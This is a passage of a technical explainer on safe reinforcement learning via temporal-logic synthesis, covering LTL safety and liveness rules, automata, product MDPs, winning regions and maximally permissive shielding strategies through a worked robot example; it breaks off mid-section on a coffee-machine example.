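# Reinforcement learning confined to provably safe regions by temporal-logic synthesis

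## Why an exploring agent needs limits fixed in advance

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave by trying actions and collecting rewards. Outside a simulator, some actions do harm the first time the agent tries them. One family of methods therefore confines the learning to a region that is provably safe. A designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An algorithm then uses a model of the world to find every situation and action from which the agent can still keep the rule, and the agent explores only there. Computer scientists call this second step synthesis because it builds behaviour from a specification instead of checking behaviour already programmed.

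Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, combined synthesis with learning under an unknown reward, to their knowledge for the first time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed the shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent learns. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still start from the same problem as the earlier work, that agents exploring without restriction will inevitably pick harmful actions.

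### The agent, its world and its reward

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Each step also brings a numerical reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution depends only on the current state and action.

A robot with three places to be will serve as the running example.

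| Place | Action | Next place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | stay | dock |
| Dock | go | corridor |
| Dock | shortcut | workshop |
| Corridor | back | dock |
| Corridor | forward | workshop |
| Workshop | direct | dock with probability 0.9, otherwise still the workshop |
| Workshop | careful | corridor |

The robot's only rule is that it must never spend three consecutive steps away from the dock, for example because its battery would not last.

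A policy picks an action in each state, possibly at random; more general policies also take the history into account. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up all future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the run never ends and encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

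An agent that knew all the probabilities and rewards could, in a small world like this one, compute the best policy without trying anything. Reinforcement learning is for the case where it doesn't know them. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When action a leads from s to s′ and brings reward r, the algorithm changes one entry:

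Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between this step's estimate of the entry and the entry's current value. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the entry. All other entries stay the same, and *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) includes this as a separate case in its version of the formula.

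### What a penalty can teach, and when

The natural way to teach the robot its rule is to punish violations. Suppose the robot earns 5 points the first time it reaches the workshop on each trip from the dock, and loses 100 points at every step on which it has been away for three steps or more. The table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot goes to the corridor, then forward to the workshop, then takes "careful" back to the corridor. It has now been away for three steps, so it loses 100 points.

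After this trip, the entry for "forward" in the corridor is 2.5, half of the 5 points, and the entry for "careful" in the workshop is about −48.9. Every other entry is still zero. The robot could not have used the table to avoid breaking the rule, because the table held no information about the rule until the robot broke it. The penalty also lowered the wrong entry. The mistake was choosing "forward", because once the robot is in the workshop on its second step away, "careful" is certain to break the rule and "direct" breaks it one time in ten. But the update for "forward" uses only the best entry in the workshop, which is now "direct" at zero, so the next such trip raises "forward" to 3.75. "Careful" now has a very low score, although it is the only choice sure to keep the rule when the robot has come by the shortcut and is on its first step away.

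Part of this problem arises because the table records the robot's location but not how long it has been out, which a better choice of states can fix. But however the states are chosen, the agent receives a penalty only after it has taken the action being penalized.

The problem does not fade with more training either. The theorem that Q-learning converges to the true values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. In practice, many agents explore with a method called epsilon-greedy. They pick an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise pick the one with the highest entry. With ε = 0.1 and two actions in the workshop, the robot takes the worse-looking action on 5% of its visits, however bad its entry has become. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of robot helicopters that may hit the ground while exploring.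 It adds that cleverer exploration could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random.

The size of the penalty is also a problem. A return is a sum, so enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. With the numbers above, a robot that takes the shortcut out and "direct" home averages about 1.84 points per step in the long run, penalties included. A robot that comes home by "careful" and "back" never breaks the rule and averages 1.67. A robot perfectly trained to maximize its long-run average would therefore break the rule on about one trip in a hundred. The careful route has the higher average only if the penalty exceeds about 133, and that threshold grows in proportion to the 5 points, so a designer who doesn't know the rewards in advance doesn't know what penalty to set. An enormous penalty isn't a safe default either. Mani,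 Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a local optimum and discourage it from exploring regions that are risky but rewarding.

It matters which period a safety claim covers. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) separates safe deployment, where the finished agent satisfies the constraints but may violate them in training, from safe exploration, where the guarantee covers training too. According to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), practical algorithms based on deep learning may perform satisfactorily after convergence but usually guarantee nothing before it. That can be acceptable if all training happens in a simulator, but it doesn't protect a person standing next to a robot that is still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues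 define safe reinforcement learning in the stricter sense, requiring the agent to satisfy the specification during learning as well as execution.

In general, no learner can meet that demand without prior knowledge, however clever it is. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action leads to a permanently good outcome, another leads to a permanently bad one, and the agent has no hint which is which. Any algorithm can only guess, so every method with a meaningful guarantee has to assume something. Perhaps the simplest assumption is that the agent knows the exact safety constraint from the start.

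### Writing the rule in temporal logic

To compute with a constraint, a designer has to state it exactly. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, is the usual language. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite sequence of steps. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, yes-or-no facts that hold or fail at each step. The robot needs only d ("at the dock") and w ("in the workshop"). Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators:

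| Formula | Name | True at a step if | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X φ | next | φ is true one step later | X d: at the dock on the next step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step | F w: visits the workshop at some point |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step | G d: never leaves the dock |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | (not w) U d: reaches the dock, and stays out of the workshop until then |

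"Next" and "until" would be enough, since F φ means the same as "true U φ" and G φ the same as "not F not φ". Some authors, including Wen and colleagues, write X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box.

The robot's rule is

G(d or X d or X X d)

Inside the brackets, d means that the robot is at the dock now, X d that it will be there on the next step, and X X d on the step after that. At least one of the three has to be true. The G in front means that this must hold at every step of the run, so the robot can never spend three steps in a row away from the dock. The sequence dock, corridor, workshop, dock has not broken the rule so far. The sequence dock, corridor, workshop, corridor has, because at its second step none of the three is true, and nothing the robot does later can change that.

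This makes the rule a safety specification, which informally requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every sequence that violates a safety specification starts with a finite "bad prefix", and every continuation of that prefix also violates the specification. The bad thing can be a single state, such as a water tank holding less than one litre, or a pattern over time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

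A liveness requirement is one that any finite history can still be extended to satisfy. For example, G F w, "always eventually the workshop", requires the robot to keep returning to the workshop forever. A robot that has sat at the dock for a million steps has violated neither G F w nor its safety rule, and it will never violate the safety rule if it stays there. Safety specifications often allow an agent to do nothing, so the reason to go out has to come from a reward or a liveness requirement. The definition of liveness counts any continuation one could write down, including those that are physically impossible. If somebody locks the workshop for good, the robot can no longer satisfy G F w in practice, but the history alone doesn't contradict the requirement, so detecting the problem takes a model of the world.

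### Sure, almost sure, or probable enough

A formula is true or false of a single run, but a policy in an uncertain world can produce many runs, so "the policy satisfies the rule" can mean three things.

- Sure satisfaction: the formula holds on every possible run. A robot that endlessly repeats "shortcut", "careful", "back" keeps its three-step rule in this sense.
- Almost-sure satisfaction: the formula holds with probability 1. A robot in the workshop that repeats "direct" until it works will reach the dock with probability 1, although a run on which "direct" fails forever is conceivable.
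- Threshold satisfaction: the formula holds with at least a stated probability. A robot that makes one trip by the shortcut, repeats "direct" until it is home and then stays there keeps the three-step rule with probability 0.99, since only two failures in a row break it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write the threshold version as P≥λ(φ), where λ is the required probability. Setting λ = 1 gives the almost-sure case. Wen and colleagues use the sure case, in which a strategy wins only if all its runs satisfy the formula.

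For safety specifications in a finite MDP, sure and almost-sure satisfaction are equivalent. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, and every possible finite history has positive probability, so if a violating run is possible, the probability of satisfying the specification is below 1. The two can differ for liveness specifications, as in the example of the robot with the unreliable "direct".

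### Known rule, unknown reward

Wen and colleagues motivate their approach with a path planner for an autonomous vehicle. Some requirements are non-negotiable, such as keeping to the correct lane and not running red lights, and the designer can write them down before the vehicle moves. Other criteria depend on the occasion or the operator's taste, and may become known only once the system is in use. Wen and colleagues therefore treat the first kind as a temporal-logic specification and the second as an unknown reward. Synthesis extracts what they call the operating envelope, which consists of the states the agent may occupy and the actions it may take in each while still guaranteeing the specification. The agent then searches within this envelope for the behavior with the highest reward. It cannot violate the specification to get a larger reward, because the actions that would do so are unavailable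 to it.

To fix limits in advance, the designer has to know which transitions are possible as well as the rule itself. In the Heaven or Hell problem, knowing that it must stay out of Hell is little use to an agent that can't tell which action leads there. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal is detectable. The method must therefore rule out every state from which the fall is no longer avoidable, and finding those states requires a model for reasoning ahead. The robot's "forward" is the same kind of move, because it is legal when the robot makes it but can't be put right afterwards.

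The guarantee determines how detailed the model must be. For sure satisfaction, the designer needs only the support, the list of next states that each action can produce, so it doesn't matter whether "direct" works nine times in ten or five times in ten. Guaranteeing satisfaction with at least a given probability below 1 generally requires the transition probabilities as well. Alshiekh and colleagues add that a coarse model is enough if it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can happen in the real world.

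This is still a strong assumption, since reinforcement learning normally starts from an unknown world, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that the safety-relevant dynamics most shielding methods assume are seldom available in practice. Any omission in the model carries over to the guarantee. If the robot's designer forgot that "direct" can fail, synthesis would permit "forward" from the corridor followed by "direct", and the real robot would break its rule on one such trip in ten.

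## Turning a temporal-logic rule into a product model

The robot's Q-learning table went wrong partly because it recorded where the robot was but not how long it had been out. Any mechanism that tracks only the robot's location has the same problem in the workshop. Forbidding "careful" there removes the only sure way home after the shortcut, but permitting it lets the robot break its rule after "forward".

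The only missing information is a small number, the count of steps away from the dock. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can track it. The automaton reads a run step by step, and its current state summarizes the history that still matters to the rule. Combining the automaton with the MDP gives a product MDP, whose current state again contains all the information the rule needs.

### An automaton for bad prefixes

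At each step the automaton reads a letter, which is the set of atomic propositions true at that step. For the robot the letter is {d} at the dock, {w} in the workshop and {} in the corridor. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a tuple

(Q, Σ, q₀, δ, F)

where Q is a finite set of states, Σ is the set of possible letters, q₀ is the initial state and F is the set of accepting states. The transition function δ gives exactly one next state δ(q, σ) for each state q and letter σ, which is what "deterministic" means.

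A DFA accepts a finite sequence if reading it leaves the DFA in a state in F. Every safety formula has a DFA that accepts exactly its bad prefixes, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shields on this fact. The term "accepting" can be misleading here, because the agent has already broken the rule when the DFA reaches an accepting state.

The robot's automaton has the states 0, 1, 2 and "broken", where the numbers count consecutive steps away from the dock. It starts in 0. From any numbered state, a letter containing d moves it to 0. Any other letter moves it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to "broken", which it never leaves. On the sequence dock, corridor, workshop, corridor, the automaton goes through 0, 1, 2 and "broken".

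### Requirements that have no bad prefix

A liveness requirement has no bad prefixes, so its automaton has to classify whole infinite runs. Such automata, called ω-automata, accept or reject a run based on which states or transitions it visits infinitely often.

| Condition | What the automaton specifies | It accepts a run if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Büchi | a set B of states | the run visits B infinitely often |
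| Rabin | pairs of sets (J₁, K₁), …, (Jₘ, Kₘ) | for at least one pair, the run visits Jᵢ only finitely often and Kᵢ infinitely often |
| Parity | a whole number, or "color", on each transition | the smallest color that occurs infinitely often is even |

Two states are enough for G F w, "always eventually the workshop". One state means that the last letter contained w, and the other means that it didn't. B contains only the first state.

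The formula F G d, which requires the robot to eventually stay at the dock forever, is harder because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes it. If one did, we could keep the robot at the dock until the automaton visited B, which must happen because a robot that stays there forever satisfies the formula. We could then send the robot out for one step, bring it back and wait for B again. Repeating this forever would give a run that visits B infinitely often, so the automaton would accept it even though the robot keeps leaving the dock, which violates the formula.

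A deterministic Rabin automaton for F G d has two states, "last letter had d" and "last letter lacked d". The first state goes in K and the second in J. A parity automaton can give color 2 to letters with d and color 1 to letters without it. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) note in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* that deterministic parity automata can express every LTL formula. Parity conventions differ between authors, and Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, accepts a run if its largest recurring color is odd.

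The other option is to keep the simple Büchi condition and give up some determinism. A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same letter, and it accepts a sequence if at least one way of choosing among them produces an accepting run. The right choice can depend on the rest of the sequence, which an agent in a random environment has not yet seen when it has to choose.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this problem, using an automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of a's and b's, but only through a run that predicts each letter correctly before it arrives. If a fair coin produces the letters, the probability of n correct predictions in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of an accepting run is 0, even though the sequence satisfies the requirement with probability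 1.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) restricts the choices enough to avoid this. Its states fall into two parts. The second part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and cannot be left once entered. For F G d, the first part is a single state, and the automaton can stay there for any number of steps. At any step it may jump to the second part, where each further d counts as accepting and the first letter without d leads to a dead end. The agent decides when to jump, and can wait until the robot has come home for good.

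Bozkurt illustrates the point with the formula "eventually always a, or eventually always b". An agent that commits to b before taking the action that leads there can produce a run that satisfies the formula but that the automaton rejects. Another policy can always produce the same run and commit later, so the agent loses nothing if it chooses well. With some LDBAs, however, the highest probability of an accepting run can be lower than the highest probability of satisfying the requirement. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata always have this property, and the usual constructions of LDBAs ensure it.

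Sure satisfaction of a liveness requirement is more demanding because the environment is then in effect an opponent that can choose any next state with positive probability. It can wait for the agent to jump and then choose states that make the jump a mistake. Esparza and colleagues say that LDBAs are not deterministic enough for synthesis against such an environment, so they convert them into deterministic parity automata. Safety specifications avoid this problem because a bad-prefix automaton is already deterministic.

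### The product MDP

Let the MDP have states S, actions A, transition probabilities P, initial state s₀ and a labeling function L that gives the letter L(s) for each state s. The product with an automaton (Q, Σ, q₀, δ, F) is another MDP:

- Its states are the pairs (s, q) with s in S and q in Q.
- It starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), since the automaton reads the first state's letter at once.
- It has the same actions as the original, and the label of (s, q) is L(s).
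- Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise.
- A run violates the safety specification if it enters S × F, the set of pairs whose automaton part is in F.

For a Rabin condition, the last item changes. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) replace each pair (Jᵢ, Kᵢ) with (S × Jᵢ, S × Kᵢ), and the agent has to reach a part of the product where it can satisfy one of the pairs forever. An LDBA also needs extra actions. Bozkurt adds one for each possible jump, which changes q and leaves the agent where it is.

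In this definition the automaton reads the label of the state the agent enters. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) uses the label of the state the agent leaves, as does Bozkurt. The choice doesn't affect which infinite runs satisfy the formula, but with the second convention the automaton is one step behind, so the robot's product would reach "broken" a step after the violation. Mixing the two conventions makes deadlines wrong by one step.

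If the automaton is deterministic, the history determines its state, so each run of the original MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability at each step. Svoreňová and colleagues use the same correspondence for strategies, and the probability that a strategy meets the acceptance condition in the product equals the probability that the corresponding strategy satisfies the formula in the original MDP.

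The correspondence also shows where the memory goes. A memoryless policy f in the product picks an action f(s, q) from the current pair. To use it in the original MDP, the agent runs the automaton alongside. After the history s₀ s₁ … sₙ, the automaton has read L(s₀), L(s₁), …, L(sₙ) and is in some state qₙ, and the agent takes the action

f′(s₀ s₁ … sₙ) = f(sₙ, qₙ)

So f′ depends on the history only through qₙ, which has at most |Q| possible values, and f′ is therefore a finite-memory policy. Fu and Topcu add that memoryless deterministic policies in the product are enough to maximize the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, so more memory wouldn't raise that probability.

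The agent can run the automaton without knowing P, because the automaton comes from the formula alone and needs only the labels the agent observes. The agent can therefore act in the product of the automaton and an unknown environment, but computing the safe actions in advance still requires a model of that environment.

### The robot's product, transition by transition

Three places and four automaton states give 12 pairs. Four of them, (dock, 1), (dock, 2), (corridor, 0) and (workshop, 0), never occur because the count is always 0 at the dock and never 0 elsewhere. The three pairs with "broken" can be merged, since nothing that happens after a violation changes whether the rule was broken. That leaves five live states, in which the robot hasn't yet broken the rule, and one violating state.

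| Product state | Action | Next product state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (dock, 0) | stay | (dock, 0) |
| (dock, 0) | go | (corridor, 1) |
| (dock, 0) | shortcut | (workshop, 1) |
| (corridor, 1) | back | (dock, 0) |
| (corridor, 1) | forward | (workshop, 2) |
| (workshop, 1) | direct | (dock, 0) with probability 0.9, otherwise (workshop, 2) |
| (workshop, 1) | careful | (corridor, 2) |
| (corridor, 2) | back | (dock, 0) |
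| (corridor, 2) | forward | violation |
| (workshop, 2) | direct | (dock, 0) with probability 0.9, otherwise violation |
| (workshop, 2) | careful | violation |
| violation | any | violation |

The workshop appears twice. In (workshop, 1) the robot can take "careful" without breaking the rule on that step, and in (workshop, 2) it can't. A policy can now choose "careful" in one and "direct" in the other, which no memoryless policy in the original MDP could do. (A live state need not be a safe one: in (workshop, 2) even "direct" can fail.)

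The split also fixes part of the problem in the earlier Q-learning example. In the product, the table has separate entries for "careful" in (workshop, 1) and "careful" in (workshop, 2), so a penalty for being late no longer lowers the score of the sure way home after a shortcut. The 5-point reward for the first arrival in the workshop on each trip also depends on history, but as long as the robot follows its rule, these arrivals are exactly the moves from (dock, 0) to (workshop, 1) and from (corridor, 1) to (workshop, 2). This is a coincidence of the example, and a reward that depends on other facts about the past would need its own automaton.

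### How large the automaton gets

The product has at most |S| · |Q| states. In Bozkurt's experiments on a grid of 20 cells, a rule about avoiding some cells and ending up in one of two others gives a 4-state automaton and a product of 80 states. A six-part rule for a robot that watches a baby, recharges and fetches an adult when the baby wakes gives 47 automaton states and 940 product states.

In the worst case, |Q| is very large. According to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), translating LTL to nondeterministic automata involves an exponential increase in size, and translating it to deterministic automata involves a doubly exponential one. Roughly, each state of a nondeterministic automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the run has to satisfy, and a formula of length n has up to about 2ⁿ such sets. A deterministic automaton can't choose between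 transitions, so each of its states has to record all the sets that are still possible, and there are about 2^(2ⁿ) collections of sets.

LDBAs have the same doubly exponential worst case, even for safety specifications. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that the standard proof of the lower bound uses a language that is itself a safety specification. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) gives the complexity of checking LTL on an MDP as 2EXPTIME-complete, so some instances need doubly exponential time whatever construction is used. Once the product with a deterministic automaton exists, a linear program can compute the best probability, but the program is as large as the product.

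The sizes that people meet in practice are usually far smaller. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, counted automaton states for formulas from the literature. A nested formula that asks for a sequence of events in a fixed order came to 13 states with Owl, a widely used translation tool, and 9 after their own reduction. Other formulas grow quickly with a parameter n:

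| Formula | Method | n = 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinitely often, a now and b exactly n steps later | Owl | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Same | direct construction | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Every message gets an acknowledgement that arrives within n steps of its sending | Owl | 69 | 133 | 261 |
| Same | Owl, then reduction | 17 | 19 | 21 |

The direct construction works for formulas that require a finite pattern to occur infinitely often. The automaton can return to its initial state at any step, so it has to track only one occurrence of the pattern at a time. The resulting automaton is nondeterministic but good for MDPs. Weinhuber and colleagues prove their guarantees for probabilities in finite MDPs, so a designer can use these small automata for almost-sure and threshold satisfaction but can't simply substitute them when sure satisfaction is needed.

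An automaton's size depends more on how much history can still matter than on the length of the formula. The rule "every alarm needs a reset exactly n steps later" requires a deterministic automaton to track which of the last n steps had an alarm, which takes 2ⁿ live states (1,024 for n = 10). "Every alarm needs a reset within n steps" takes n + 1 (11 for n = 10), because a reset settles all the open alarms and only the oldest one sets the deadline. The robot's rule sets a deadline, as do many rules about batteries, timeouts and response times. When a designer can choose, a deadline is preferable to an exact delay.

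## The safe region and the most permissive strategy

In the robot's product MDP, (workshop, 2) is live but not safe, because even "direct" can break the rule there. The safe region therefore excludes some live states, and the agent must avoid actions that can lead to those states.

### A game against the environment

Finding those states amounts to solving a game between the agent and the environment. In each state of the product, the agent picks an action, and the environment then picks a next state from the action's support, the set of states the action can lead to. For example, if the robot picks "direct" in (workshop, 1), the environment can pick (dock, 0) or (workshop, 2). The agent wins if the run satisfies the specification.

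Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent because sure satisfaction has to cover every possible run, and an opponent who chooses freely among the possible outcomes can produce any of them. This doesn't assume that the world is hostile. According to *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016), several researchers argued for this view in the late 1980s because earlier synthesis methods could produce systems that were correct for only some behaviors of the environment.

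A strategy determines what the agent may do after each finite history. It wins from a state if every run it allows from there satisfies the specification. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. For a safety specification, the operating envelope consists of the winning region and, for each state in it, the actions whose possible next states are all in the region.

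### Computing the region

Let Post(s, a) be the support of action a in state s. The algorithm starts with too many states and deletes the bad ones:

1. Let W₀ be the set of all product states that are not violations.
2. Given Wᵢ, delete every state in which each action may leave the set. A state s survives if Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for at least one action a. The survivors form Wᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing, and call the remaining set W.
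4. In each state of W, keep only the actions with Post(s, a) ⊆ W.

The algorithm always stops, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last deletes at least one. W is a fixed point of step 2, meaning another round would leave it unchanged.

For the robot, W₀ contains the five live states. In the first round, the algorithm deletes (workshop, 2), where both actions can lead to a violation. It keeps the other four. For instance, "direct" still counts as a good action in (workshop, 1) because (workshop, 2) was in W₀.

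In the second round, that is no longer true. But "careful" leads from (workshop, 1) to (corridor, 2), where "back" is sure to reach the dock, so (workshop, 1) survives anyway. The corridor at count 1 also survives because of "back". Nothing else disappears, and four states remain:

| State | Allowed actions | Removed action | Reason for removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (dock, 0) | stay, go, shortcut | none | |
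| (corridor, 1) | back | forward | leads to (workshop, 2) |
| (workshop, 1) | careful | direct | may lead to (workshop, 2) |
| (corridor, 2) | back | forward | breaks the rule at once |

The workshop is therefore safe if the robot arrives by the shortcut and unsafe if it arrives through the corridor. The robot can also never use "direct", although that works nine times in ten.

W is exactly the winning region. The agent can win from any state in W because W contains no violations and the agent can always pick an action that is sure to stay in W. The agent has no winning strategy from a state that the algorithm deleted in round k, because the environment can force a violation within k steps. In round 1, every action from a deleted state has a violation among its outcomes. In a later round, every action has an outcome that is a violation or a state deleted earlier, and the environment can pick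 that outcome and continue from there.

If the algorithm deletes the initial state, no strategy can guarantee that the robot will follow the rule. The designer then learns, before the robot moves, that the rule is too strict or the robot is too limited.

### Why the value 0.9 does not matter

The algorithm used only the support of the transition probabilities, which is enough for sure satisfaction. The same region is correct for almost-sure satisfaction, because the two kinds of satisfaction are equivalent for safety rules.

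To prove the equivalence formally, take any policy π, which may be random and may depend on the history. If every possible run satisfies the specification, then the policy satisfies it with probability 1. For the other direction, suppose that some possible run violates it. Since this is a safety specification, the run starts with a bad prefix s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₙ. Let hᵢ be the history up to sᵢ. The probability of the prefix is

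π(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₀, a₀, s₁) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁) · P(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Every factor is positive because the run is possible, and there are finitely many factors, so their product is positive. Every continuation of the prefix violates the specification, so the policy violates it with at least this probability. A policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 therefore has no violating runs.

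The proof fails for liveness because a violating run needn't have a bad prefix. On the run where "direct" fails forever, the product contains infinitely many factors of 0.1, so that run has probability 0.

The size of a positive probability doesn't affect the envelope, but changing a probability from zero to a tiny positive number can shrink it drastically. Suppose "back" has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the robot in the corridor. Then (corridor, 2) no longer has an action that is sure to keep the rule, and the algorithm deletes it in the first round, along with (workshop, 2). In the second round it deletes (corridor, 1) and (workshop, 1), because each of their actions may lead to a state just deleted. Only the dock is left, and its only remaining action is "stay".

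Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*: classical shields may block most actions because they forbid any that could lead to a bad state, even with a tiny probability. A designer who wants a useful envelope therefore has to decide which rare failures to leave out of the model.

### Allowing everything that is safe

A deterministic strategy picks one action after each history, but the envelope often allows several. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, consider strategies that allow a set of actions at each step, and compare them by the runs they allow. One strategy includes another if it allows every run the other allows. Such a strategy is permissive if every run it allows is correct, and maximally permissive if it also includes every winning strategy, however much memory that strategy uses.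 Any two maximally permissive strategies include each other, so they allow the same runs.

For a safety specification, the envelope is a maximally permissive strategy. It wins because the agent never leaves W. It also includes every winning strategy. If a strategy ever allows an action with a possible outcome outside W, the environment can pick that outcome and then force a violation, so a winning strategy can only use actions from the envelope. The envelope needs no memory beyond the current product state.

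The robot's five live states have 11 state-action pairs, and the envelope keeps six. These six pairs allow three deterministic memoryless strategies, one for each action at the dock, and infinitely many that use memory or randomness. For example, the robot can go to the corridor and back seven times before taking the shortcut, or decide by tossing a coin. The envelope does not rank these strategies.

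The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for systems such as production lines, which they modeled as sequences of discrete events. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest "controllable" set of legal sequences. A set is controllable, roughly, if no event that the supervisor cannot disable can take the system out of it.

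Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterized this set as the largest fixed point of an operator Ω. The computation starts with the legal set, K₀ = L, and applies Ω repeatedly, with Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ). It finishes after finitely many rounds if finite automata can describe the sets involved. The deletion algorithm above is a similar iteration on states instead of sequences.

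Ehlers and colleagues illustrate supervision with a coffee machine that has two recipes, one with one grinding step and two brewing steps, and one with two grinding steps and three brewing steps. The supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button, but it then prevents bad coffee by limiting the machine to these recipes. It disables brewing until the machine has ground some beans. After one grinding step, it allows both grinding and brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe open. After two, it disables grinding.

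Bernet and colleagues point out that a more permissive controller may have another action available when a temporary fault blocks one, and that a designer can refine it later without running into unnecessary restrictions. When an agent's reward is unknown, permissiveness also keeps the envelope from excluding the best safe behavior before learning starts.

### Why liveness has no most permissive strategy

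If the specification includes a liveness requirement, staying in the winning region is no longer enough to satisfy it. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state game in which the environment has no moves. In s₀, the agent can stay by taking a₀ or go to s₁ by taking a₁. In s₁, its only action is a₂. The specification is F b₂, which in this game requires the agent to leave s₀ eventually.

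For every n, the strategy "stay n times, then leave" is winning. A maximally permissive strategy would have to include all of these, and so allow the stay action a₀ after any number of earlier stays. But then it would also allow the run on which the agent stays forever, which violates the specification. The game therefore has no maximally permissive strategy. Both states are in the winning region, so the run that stays forever also remains in that region.

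A strategy makes its decisions after finite histories, so if it allows every finite beginning of an infinite run, it allows the run itself. Together, the winning strategies allow every finite stay but not the infinite one, and no single strategy can allow exactly that collection of runs. A safety specification doesn't have this problem, because every infinite run that violates it already does so after finitely many steps.

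A reward can make this worse than a technical nuisance. In Wen and colleagues' example, both actions in s₀ earn 10 points and a₂ earns nothing. If there is no way back from s₁ and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that stays n times before leaving has a return of

100 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹)

This is 10 for n = 0, about 68.6 for n = 10 and about 99.5 for n = 50. The return can get as close to 100 as one likes, but only the losing strategy that never leaves achieves 100. No winning strategy is optimal, even with infinite memory, because leaving one step later would always earn more. Wen and colleagues conclude instead that an optimal winning strategy would need infinite memory.

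Bernet and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. A game with a parity condition has a most permissive winning strategy only if every run that stays in the winning region is winning. Suppose that some infinite run P stays in the region but loses. For each finite beginning of P, some winning strategy follows P that far and then switches to a strategy that wins from the state it has reached. A most permissive strategy would have to include all of these strategies, so it would also allow P and would not be winning.

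There may be no unique most permissive strategy even among memoryless ones. Bernet and colleagues give a game with three states in which the agent must visit a bad state only finitely often. One winning strategy forbids only the move into the bad state, and another forbids only a move the agent needs to return there. Neither allows every move the other does, and a memoryless strategy that allows both moves loses because the agent can then visit the bad state infinitely often.

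There is always a winning strategy that includes all the memoryless winning ones. Bernet and colleagues reserve the word "permissive" for strategies with this property, as do Wen and colleagues. The two-state game has infinitely many such strategies, including one that makes the agent leave immediately and another that allows it to stay once first. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead ranks strategies by the average weight of the transitions they block.

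### Requirements that only look like liveness

Some specifications contain "eventually" and still have a maximally permissive strategy. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, describe another coffee machine, with a coffee button c and an emergency button e. The machine can brew (b) or signal a failure (f). It has two rules:

- G(c → X(f or F b)): after each request, the machine signals a failure on the next step or brews eventually.
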